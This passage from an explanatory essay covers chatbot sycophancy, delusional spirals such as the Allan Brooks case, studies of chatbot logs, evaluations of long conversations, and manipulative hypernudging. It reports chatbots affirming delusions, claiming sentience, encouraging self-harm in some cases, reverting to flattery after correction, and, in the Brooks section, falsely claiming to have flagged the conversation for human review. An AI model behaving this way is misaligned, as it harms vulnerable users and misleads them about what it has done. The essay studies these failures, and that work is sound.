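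The prosecutor can do better by designing a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore considers an incriminated defendant 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and understands exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

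Bayes' rule still limits the prosecutor, because the judge's average belief after the investigation must equal her belief before it. She thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and is certain that the other 40 are innocent, so the average is still 30%. The prosecutor gains by making her just confident enough to convict those 60, but she does not overestimate guilt on average. This protection requires knowing how the sender produces the evidence, which an unsuspecting chatbot user does not know.

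Konigsberg describes Chandra and colleagues' model as an application of Bayesian persuasion, but the two differ importantly in what the persuader knows, can hide and wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses how to investigate before learning the result, and must report it in full. The truthful sycophant sees two facts and conceals one. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes a closer case, in which a prosecutor learns the truth first and then chooses which verifiable evidence to show the judge. But that prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the sycophantic bot can leave one user certain that vaccines are safe and another certain that they are dangerous without aiming at either result.

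### Forgetting, friends and logging off

Chandra and colleagues reason that if their rational user can spiral, real people should be at least as vulnerable. This is plausible if people differ from her only by reasoning worse. But real people may be safer in some ways, because they have other sources of information, forget things and can end the conversation early.

Suppose the unsuspecting user also hears one impartial fact from elsewhere in every round. If she is nearly certain of the falsehood, a truthful but fully sycophantic bot gives her an average of 0.28 more facts for the falsehood than against it per round (64% minus 36%), while the outside source gives her 0.2 more against it than for it. The tipping point falls from 29% to about 8%. With two outside facts per round, there is no tipping point, and she moves towards the truth on average whatever she currently believes.

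This protection depends on the outside facts being impartial. Batista and Griffiths cite evidence that people often search for things like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and so get results that match what they already suspect. A user may also lose some of her other sources. For example, a chatbot advised an accountant named Eugene Torres to cut ties with his family.

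Strong corrections can work, at least in the short term. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with the standard version of GPT-4o, a second conversation rebutting the false claims reduced belief in the conspiracy by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models how a user's biases, her love of flattery and the quality of her sources affect her opinion. In that model, she can switch from a delusional view to an objective one and back.

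Forgetting also makes a large difference. If a tenth of the accumulated change in log-odds fades each round, even a bot that fabricates support every time can't push an undecided user past about 98% confidence. With the truthful bot, fading of about 3.5% per round is enough to remove the average drift towards the falsehood, but fading of 1% is not.

Ending the conversation early also helps, since no catastrophic spiral can happen in fewer than twelve rounds. But users may tend to leave when the bot contradicts them, in which case those who remain will have heard an unusually high proportion of agreement.

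The model also assumes that every round brings fresh, independent facts. Real conversations often repeat facts, and a user who recognises a repeated one shouldn't count it as evidence again. But if she mistakes it for new evidence, she could become overconfident even faster than the model predicts. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds that the model reduces complex beliefs to a question with two answers. The model therefore can't predict how often real users will spiral.

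### What the user tells her friends

Konigsberg extended the model by having the user talk to a friend for ten rounds after her conversation with the bot. The friend treats her as an ordinary honest source. When the bot was fully sycophantic and fabricated information, the friend's final belief in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than if the bot had been impartial. When the bot was sycophantic but truthful, the difference was only 1.6 points.

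Konigsberg found that informing users did little to protect their friends. At a sycophancy rate of 0.8 with a fabricating bot, the friend's belief in the truth was 9.4 points lower if the user was informed and 9.8 points lower if she was unsuspecting. He concludes that informed users protect themselves but still pass on a hidden bias.

An informed user who talks to a highly sycophantic fabricating bot learns that it is unreliable and stays close to 50%. If she then talks to an undecided friend, her reports favour each side about equally, so the friend also stays near 50% on average. The friend learns less than if the user had talked to an impartial bot, but is no worse off than if the user had never talked to a bot. The friends of unsuspecting users can have a similar average belief, but because some of those users have become certain of the truth and others of the falsehood.

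## What happens in long chatbot conversations

The model of a rational user and a sycophantic bot shows that a delusional spiral is possible, but not how real chatbots behave over hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline when he first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

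OpenAI published this in August 2025, after Matt and Maria Raine sued the company. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, as Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Adam had started using ChatGPT regularly for homework help the previous September, according to Tuquero (2025), and by March he was telling it that it was his only friend. OpenAI later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, the company announced further updates for risks that emerge over time.

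In OpenAI's example, a reviewer would object to the late reply on its own, whereas the sixty reassuring replies about a quarrel are worrying only in total. Evaluators who test only opening messages will miss both problems. They could catch the degradation OpenAI admitted by testing replies deep into a conversation, but that wouldn't be enough to catch an accumulation of replies that each seem fine. Real cases often seem to involve both problems.

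### The case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, got Brooks's permission to analyse the transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the National Security Agency.

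Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, and that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He spiralled for about three weeks. If most of those hours fell within that period, he was talking to ChatGPT for more than seven hours a day, which left little time for any influence to fade between exchanges.

Adler ran a sample of the messages through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released a few months earlier. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, the sample contained 200 messages, and the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique. Telling someone once that he has an unusual mind is harmless, but doing so in nine messages out of ten is a pattern that OpenAI's own software could have counted.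 The percentages are hard to interpret without the rates for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot that helps someone plan a garden may also agree with nearly everything he writes.

Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini, which had played no part in the original conversation. He then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It replied that it had escalated the conversation to OpenAI and marked it for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can do neither. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

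### What chatbots wrote in nineteen people's logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) is based on the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced psychological harm that they or their relatives linked to chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, because a minority of very long conversations contained most of the messages.

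The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as a user assigning personhood to the chatbot or a chatbot dismissing evidence against the user's ideas. They then used a language model to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. It did worse on some rare codes. The researchers checked all 133 messages it had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82.

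| What the message did | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gave the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed that other people admired the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

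Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages by one figure and more than 80% by another. Both figures count summaries of what the user had said, which a good listener also gives, so they probably overstate the amount of flattery. But the chatbots often restated a user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that it was unique and had enormous implications.

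Claims of affection and sentience tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk for longer and draw more affection from it. It is impossible to tell from the logs which explanation is right, and Moore and colleagues don't claim to know.

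The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases, although the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 17%. A reviewer could have objected to any of these replies individually.

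Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study therefore describes delusional conversations but doesn't measure how often conversations become delusional. It also has no comparison group of people who talked to the same chatbots about consciousness or physics for months and remained well.

### Four pathways of influence

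Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed essentially the same logs to estimate who was influencing whom. They classified each of 390,447 messages as endorsing a delusion or not. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs.

Their statistical model predicts the log-odds that the next message will endorse a delusion. It starts from a baseline for each person and adds the influence of earlier endorsements, which fades by a fixed proportion at each turn. Influence can take four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user's earlier messages to her later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones.

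A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones, because the language model receives the whole conversation so far each time it writes a new reply. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that models adapt their output to patterns in this text, and give those patterns more weight as relevant material accumulates. A model that has treated a delusion as true in forty replies is therefore more likely to do so in the next one.

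Mehta and colleagues estimated a strength and a half-life for each pathway. Strength is the influence of one endorsement before any fading. A half-life of one turn means that half of that influence is gone by the time the influenced party has sent one more message. The "next message" and "ceiling" columns are derived from the paper's equations and estimates but do not appear in it. The ceiling is the most influence a pathway can have if every earlier message on it endorses the delusion.

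| Pathway | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Effect on next message | Ceiling | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.09 |

A user's message has the largest immediate effect. That effect starts at 5.68 and falls to 1.3 by the time the chatbot replies, which is still enough to multiply the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5. After two more replies, it is almost gone. The chatbot's influence on the user starts weaker and lasts longer, but it also falls below 0.1 within three of the user's messages.

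The lasting influences are those each party has on itself, and these add up over successive messages. One delusional reply adds about 0.9 to the log-odds that the chatbot's next reply will be delusional. About three quarters of that effect remains when a second delusional reply follows, which brings the total to 1.7. Five in a row bring it to about 2.9, which multiplies the odds by nearly twenty, and the total levels off at 3.9. The arithmetic is the same as for pushes of 0.1 that partly fade, but these pushes are larger and fade faster. The chatbot's direct influence on the user, by contrast, almost reaches its ceiling of 0.9 after three replies.

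Fading limits how much influence can build up through each pathway, but the pathways also reinforce each other. Under the average estimates, a chatbot message at the start of a conversation has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion, and a user message has about a 5% chance. After a long run in which both have endorsed it every time, the chances are about 95% and 72%. If the user then stops but the chatbot has so far continued, the chatbot's next reply still has about an 80% chance of endorsing the delusion, even after the user's influence has faded completely.

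In the Bayesian model of sycophancy, the bot switches sides as soon as the user does. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that a real chatbot is more likely to stick to what it has already said. In their logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average. It multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven (a log-odds increase of at least 2) for about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the user's influence on herself did so for about 3% of user messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the initial push.

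These estimates are of little use for judging how influence accumulates over months. The model resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so it can't measure what carries over from one conversation to the next. Something probably did carry over, since people remember their conversations, and one participant repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. The half-lives also describe what people write, which may differ from what they believe. A user who stops discussing her cosmic mission to ask for a recipe may still believe in the mission as strongly as before.

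### Why the logs can't prove influence

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which chatbots could echo users' delusions but could not influence users. This version fitted the logs much worse, so knowing whether the chatbot has just endorsed a delusion helps predict whether the user will do so next, even after accounting for what the user wrote before.

This kind of evidence is called *Granger causality*, after the economist Clive Granger, and it doesn't prove that one thing causes another. A falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that something they didn't observe could have driven both sides of the conversation. A user who hasn't slept for two nights might become more delusional over an evening whatever the chatbot writes, while its replies follow her mood.

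The model's design makes this problem worse because it gives each person one baseline for all of her conversations. If she talks about a faster-than-light engine in some conversations and dinner in others, delusional messages will cluster in the engine conversations simply because of the topic. Some of that clustering may be counted as lasting influence, which could inflate the self-influence estimates for both the person and the chatbot.

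Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on users could also come from the labelling. The language model that labelled each message was given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have led it to label an ambiguous answer from the user as delusional. About a third of the user messages that it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

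An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that endorses delusions or to one that doesn't, but Mehta and colleagues rightly consider this unethical. Experimenting on the chatbot is much easier because nobody is harmed and researchers can change the conversation history while keeping everything else the same. They can give the chatbot the same message with and without a long history and compare the replies.

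### The same message with and without a history

Nicholls and colleagues tested five models. One of the researchers first played a depressed and withdrawn user called Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. It began with speculation about whether the world is a simulation. By the end, the chatbot had named itself Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness, and Lee believed he could edit reality. The researchers then sent each model a set of worrying messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication, with either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns, or all of it as context. Human raters scored each reply for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it.

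The conversation history clearly changed GPT-4o's responses. Its average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. When asked about consciousness with no history, it denied having any, but with the full history it described itself as an emergent mind. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, it assured him that the glitches were real.

Long conversations don't inevitably weaken a model's safeguards. Given the same history, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more as it grew longer, and often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed by the change of direction. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65, and didn't change significantly. Testing only single messages would have revealed Grok's risk, but underestimated GPT-4o's and missed some of the strengths of the two safer models.

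The study used one role-played history and mostly one reply per message, so the individual scores are imprecise. GPT-5 Instant wrote all of the earlier replies, and the other models received them as if they were their own. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can recover once a conversation has gone badly wrong. It doesn't show whether a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 would have let the conversation get that far. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing recovery separately because a chatbot that sends billions of messages will inevitably send some bad ones.

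A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that recovery is still difficult for some newer models. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation*, Luthra (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated users who presented delusional claims. When he gave a model the claims it had affirmed in conversation, but in isolation, it criticised them correctly, so it had the knowledge it needed during the conversation but failed to use it.

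Luthra also tried to correct the models mid-conversation. He told them to be honest or that their replies had made the user more confident, or asked them to assess their own behaviour. Each intervention produced open disagreement, but once the simulated user resumed, the models drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns. His best explanation is that one correction can't outweigh a long record of the model's own validating replies. That explanation fits the strong self-influence that Mehta and colleagues estimated, but Luthra hasn't tested it, and he ran most of his interventions only on Haiku 5.5.

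Tests of single messages would miss this kind of failure. Yet Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, note that earlier work on chatbots and mental health largely evaluated general therapeutic quality or whether a chatbot detected a crisis in a single turn. Chatbots can also fail on much simpler subjects when a user persists. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study in which users insisted on plain falsehoods, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models tested affirmed the falsehood in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

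### When the test differs from the product

Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets their software send messages directly to the model. Ordinary users reach the same models through an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two. They used a language model to play a user in 14 scenarios involving conspiracies, mania or pseudoscience. They ran each scenario for 20 turns with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, once through the API and once by pasting the messages into ChatGPT by hand.

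GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the app, though the difference was smaller. Testing through the API can therefore overstate or understate a model's harmful behaviour in the app. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn.

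The two models referred users to help about equally often in the app, but at different times. GPT-4o made the most referrals around the fourth turn and fewer and fewer after that, much like the failure OpenAI had described. GPT-5 made few at first and more as the conversation became more worrying. An evaluator who stopped after four turns would have preferred GPT-4o on this measure, and one who looked only at the total would have found little difference.

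Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour in GPT-5 through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios in October, they found roughly the reverse, although the model's name hadn't changed. The improvement shows that companies can reduce harmful behaviour, but also that a certificate for a named model may become outdated without anyone outside the company noticing.

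Their conversations were still far shorter than Brooks's, and they turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats to keep the scenarios separate. The human graders agreed with each other only moderately. The models are now old, and GPT-4o has been retired. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since introduced *DelusionEval*, an evaluation of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, which could help show whether newer models have improved.

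### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

Experiments on chatbots show that a user can change what a chatbot writes, and that the chatbot's own earlier replies can keep it from changing back. They can't show how a chatbot affects a real user, because the user in these experiments is a researcher playing a part or another language model. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected don't settle this either, because a person who arrived with a delusion, or was about to develop one anyway, could produce similar logs.

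Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, think the popular terms for these cases obscure this uncertainty. "AI psychosis" covers people whose existing illness got worse, people who fell in love with a chatbot, and people who came to believe it connected them to angels. Some of them may not be psychotic, since psychosis involves losing contact with the shared world and not just holding an odd belief. Grouping cases because they all involve AI may also be unhelpful to doctors, since similar beliefs can call for different treatments. A patient who believes his neighbours are spying on him, for example, might have schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease.

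Delusions have long involved the technology of the day. Nielsen and Osler mention James Tilly Matthews, who, according to an account published in 1810, believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. A delusion about a chatbot is therefore not in itself evidence that the chatbot caused it.

The term "AI-induced psychosis" explicitly presents AI as the cause, and Nielsen and Osler compare it to calling an illness "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may contribute to a breakdown, but usually alongside other causes. They suggest that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. They think it more plausible that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that vulnerable people may also seek out more intense conversations with them.

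The argument from numbers is good evidence against a large effect on the typical user, but weaker evidence against a serious effect on a few. If a chatbot with 900 million users caused delusions in one in ten thousand, that would be 90,000 people, and they could be hard to distinguish from the many who develop delusions every year without a chatbot. A chatbot can also cause harm by aggravating an existing vulnerability. If someone would have had an eccentric theory anyway, but would have kept his job and marriage had he not used the chatbot, the chatbot harmed him.

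Brooks's case alone can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. He had no psychiatric history and recovered with help from another chatbot, which seems to favour the view that the chatbot was the cause. But Nielsen and Osler point out that some people develop delusions suddenly, without an obvious trigger, and make a good recovery within a few weeks. They suggest that many of the reported cases may be of this kind, and Brooks's three weeks would fit that pattern. His case does show that ChatGPT kept supplying new content for the delusion and reasons to act on it, which is harder to attribute to Brooks alone.

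Nielsen and Osler worry that long chatbot conversations can lead to *existential drift*, a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary to someone. Other people normally help keep this sense stable, because they have their own view of the world and sometimes disagree. A sycophantic chatbot can feel like another person but only adapts to the user, so she may feel that she shares her world with someone even as it becomes more private.

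They argue that this can happen without psychosis or even a false belief. If they are right, measuring influence by changes in belief would miss part of it. A researcher could ask a user about every factual claim in her conversations and find no errors, even if she now cared about little outside those conversations. Their proposal is philosophical, and testing it would require tracking over time whom people talk to and whose disagreement they still take seriously.

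## Hypernudging and whether a system can manipulate when no message does

In the delusional conversations, chatbots wrote many replies that a reviewer could have objected to. A system can also influence people with only harmless messages, by choosing who gets which message and when. If its choices exploit people's weak moments, it may be manipulating them even though none of its messages is manipulative.

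### From nudges to hypernudges

A *nudge* changes the setting in which people make a choice in a way that predictably affects what they do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. For example, a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake can expect customers to take more fruit.

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argued that large-scale data had made a much stronger form of nudging possible. *Hypernudging* means steering people by continually adjusting the options and information they see in response to data about them. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a turn, tracks where the driver goes and, if she ignores the suggestion, works out a new one from her new position and the traffic. Neither forces her to do anything, but the software repeatedly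 uses data about what she does to adjust what it shows her next.

The loop also uses data about other people, so a company can apply to one user what it has learned from millions of strangers. Yeung thinks this is why hypernudges are so powerful. A fixed nudge that fails on someone will probably keep failing, whereas a hypernudging system can try something else, and can do so with millions of people at once. She argues that hypernudges are powerful but doesn't measure their power. The loop's advantage depends on how much people vary, because if everyone responded to the fruit in the same way every day, a company would gain nothing from watching them.

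Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that personalisation alone doesn't separate a hypernudge from an ordinary nudge. In one study, American high-school students received texts about their financial aid applications, with wording that depended on how far each student had got. This took only a short script and an ordinary texting system. Mills concludes that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge. The texts arguably fit this definition too, so he distinguishes hypernudges by how fast they change and how wide a range of data they use, which makes the difference one of degree.

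His more useful observation is that hypernudges continue after people resist them. A speed hump has no further effect on a driver once she has crossed it at full speed. Similarly, if someone declines to become an organ donor when he passes his driving test, no official comes back to ask whether he would donate just his kidneys. A hypernudging system does make further attempts like this, and often the only way to escape it completely is to stop using the service. That is harder with a social network that all of one's friends use than with a map.

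### Ten approved messages

Suppose an online clothes shop's app sends each customer one message every evening from a fixed list of ten. A lawyer and a psychologist have approved the whole list, which includes "Delivery is free today" and "You deserve something nice".

One customer feels lonely and low on three evenings in a 30-day month. On those evenings, "You deserve something nice" has a 30% chance of leading her to buy something. On any other evening, or with any other message, the chance is 2%. (These numbers are invented.)

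The shop could shuffle the messages, so that each goes out three times a month whatever her mood. Or it could send "You deserve something nice" on her three low evenings and spread the other nine messages over the remaining 27.

| | Shuffled | Chosen by mood |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on the list | 10 | 10 |
| Times each message goes out in a month | 3 | 3 |
| Her purchases in a year | 8 | 17 |
| Her purchases in a year on low evenings | 2 | 11 |

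Both policies send the same messages equally often. They differ only in which message goes out on which evening, yet the second policy doubles her purchases, and all the extra purchases fall on evenings when she is low.

The shop could arrive at the second policy without anyone planning it. It might start by shuffling the messages and recording what each customer buys, the time of night, and how fast she scrolls. "You deserve something nice" would reach this customer on a low evening only about once every three months, so the app would learn slowly from her alone. But a million similar customers would produce about 300,000 such cases in the first month. The software doesn't need a concept of loneliness to find that one message sells well to people who scroll at a certain speed late at night. Mills calls one drawback of such systems the burden of experimentation, because they learn what works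 by trying things out on their users.

A reviewer can't tell which policy the shop uses from the list of messages, because the list is the same for both. Nor can she tell from the customer's message history, unless she also knows the customer's moods. Even then, a single match is weak evidence, since the shuffled policy would send "You deserve something nice" on one low evening in ten. It would match all three low evenings by chance in only one month out of 4,060, but among a million such customers, that would happen to about 246 people every month. A better test is to run the policy on the same customer with different mood data and check whether the message changes.

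One could argue that the manipulation is in the exchange after all, because it is wrong to send that message to someone you know is lonely. That may be right, but a reviewer would then have to look beyond the messages to learn why the app chose that one.

This example suggests distinguishing between manipulative messages, policies and systems. A *manipulative message* works through its content, like a countdown clock for an offer that never ends. A *manipulative policy* may send only honest messages but use people's weaknesses to choose among them. A *manipulative system* also includes the people and procedures that keep changing the policy. If the shop compares two policies every week and keeps whichever sells more, an engineer might find every change reasonable, yet a year of them could lead to the rule about low evenings. According to Yeung, Facebook typically made two or three changes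 a week to its News Feed algorithm around 2015. So innocuous steps can add up in a system's design as well as in its conversations with a user.

Many systems don't have an approved list. Couldry (2025), in *When the hypernudge becomes the rule in platform advertising*, discusses Mark Zuckerberg's claim that Meta can replace advertising agencies with AI-driven processes. Software that writes the advertisements as well as choosing who sees them can also adapt the wording to each person. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) reports a worry about "hypersuasion", meaning influence that is overpowering, cheap and easy to use on a large scale. The shop example is a reason to take this worry seriously, since ten fixed messages were enough to double one customer's purchases. But that result depended on an invented 30% response rate, and real people may respond much less.

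### What makes the policy manipulative

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. They give an example that closely resembles the shop. A doctor's advertisement with his contact details is usually harmless, but they consider it manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertisement appears only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when those people probably feel worst.

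On this account, the shop's second policy exploits a vulnerability and is also hidden. The customer can see that the message is an advertisement, but she doesn't know that it came tonight because she is feeling low. For Susser and colleagues, the main harm is to her autonomy, because she acts for reasons she hasn't recognised or endorsed. They think a manipulator does this harm even when he steers someone toward her own goals, though the benefit may sometimes justify the harm.

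The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the focus on hiddenness is a mistake. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), he points out that it is unclear what has to be hidden. It could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence was produced. If it were the last, any unlabelled AI-written text would count as manipulative.

Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence view, as with the nagging teenager, is that manipulation can be open. In *(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk 2022), a marketer called Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. As an expert on targeted advertising, she knows exactly why. She had no plans to have children, but she begins to have doubts. The advertisers behave the same way whether she knows or not, so Klenk thinks her knowledge can't determine whether they are manipulative.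 He adds that the hidden-influence view encourages governments to educate users when they should be regulating manipulators.

Susser and colleagues hold that once someone knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. They suspect that apparent cases of open manipulation are usually failed attempts at hidden manipulation. This is fairly convincing for a single advertisement but less so for hundreds, because Zaire has to discount every one of them, while the advertisers need only a few to work. In a related point about the burden of avoidance, Mills argues that ignoring a nudge always takes some effort, and that the total effort grows when a system keeps producing new nudges.

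Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she has to do so. Klenk (2024, in *Rethinking Manipulation*) calls this indifference instead, because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. The shop's app fits this description. It sends "You deserve something nice" because the message sells, regardless of whether the customer has any reason to buy a jumper.

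On Klenk's account, even a message that gives someone a real reason to act can be manipulative. "Delivery is free today" gives the customer a real reason to buy now, but it counts as manipulation if the app sends it only because it sells and would send something else if that sold better. Klenk accepts this implication. He suggests that a politician who uses rational arguments only because they win votes is also acting manipulatively. His account also covers parents who will use any method that gets a small child to do something, although he suspects that this is often permissible.

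Klenk acknowledges that the account could classify too many AI systems as manipulative. In the shop example, if the company wrote all ten messages just to sell clothes, the shuffled policy may also be manipulative, and indifference alone then can't explain why choosing by mood is worse. Susser and colleagues can explain it, because only choosing by mood exploits her low evenings. Their emphasis on vulnerability therefore seems worth keeping even if Klenk is right that manipulation needn't be hidden.

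### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

The shop might reply that nobody at the company decided to target lonely people. Engineers told the software to increase sales, and it found a correlation. If manipulation requires someone with a plan, as the definition by Susser and colleagues implies, perhaps nobody has manipulated the customer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still calls it an open question how manipulation appears when the manipulator is an AI system.

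One response is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, suggests that an AI system's intention could come from its designer, the product's purpose, the user or the system's foreseeable effects. This works well if a manager asked for the rule about low evenings, but less well if the rule emerged from the data. The analysis concedes that intention becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designer. Foreseeability helps somewhat. The shop may not have foreseen the rule in the first month, but once its analysts could see that one message sold best to unhappy people, it would be hard to call the effect an accident.

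Even an explicit bad intention may have little connection to a particular message. Klenk quotes Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who said its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". But Klenk points out that the link between that general aim and what a particular user saw is tenuous. Several companies may also share responsibility. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that advertisers, platform operators and model developers can all shape what an AI agent does through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.

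Another response treats the system's optimisation objective as a stand-in for intention. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) argues that influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because it optimises for engagement, so its influence is not accidental. Similarly, the app keeps sending "You deserve something nice" on evenings when the user feels low because doing so has sold clothes.

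Human manipulators rarely aim at manipulation for its own sake, so the shop would have a weak objection if it pointed out that its objective is sales and contains nothing about loneliness. Klenk observes that a fraudster mostly wants the money, and deceives people because that is how he gets it. A better objection is that a system's objective distinguishes deliberate influence from accidents, but not manipulation from persuasion. A museum's app might also optimise for visits, by telling people truthfully about exhibitions they would like. So this response still needs an account of which methods are manipulative.

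A more radical response drops the requirement of intention. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson develop such a view in their 2022 paper *Manipulative Machines*. On a simple version of it, something manipulates a person if it influences her in a way that bypasses her rational decision-making. They describe a problem with that version in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*. In their example, another person triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. That person might be, say, a stranger on a train who happens to be wearing his former girlfriend's perfume. The influence bypasses Daniel's reason, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

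They conclude that we must either revise the simple view to exclude cases like Daniel's or accept that we don't know what we mean when we call a machine manipulative. They are optimistic about revising it. One possible revision adds a test that Carroll and colleagues discuss, whether the behaviour would change if its effects did. The stranger would wear her perfume even if it had no effect on Daniel, but the app would stop favouring its message on low evenings if the effect disappeared. On this revised view, the shop's policy manipulates the customer even if no one intended it to.

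Intention still matters when deciding whom to blame. A manager who asked for the rule about low evenings did something worse than one who never checked what the software had learned. But the customer loses the same money either way, and anyone deciding whether to allow the policy has the same reason to stop it.

### Teachers and old friends

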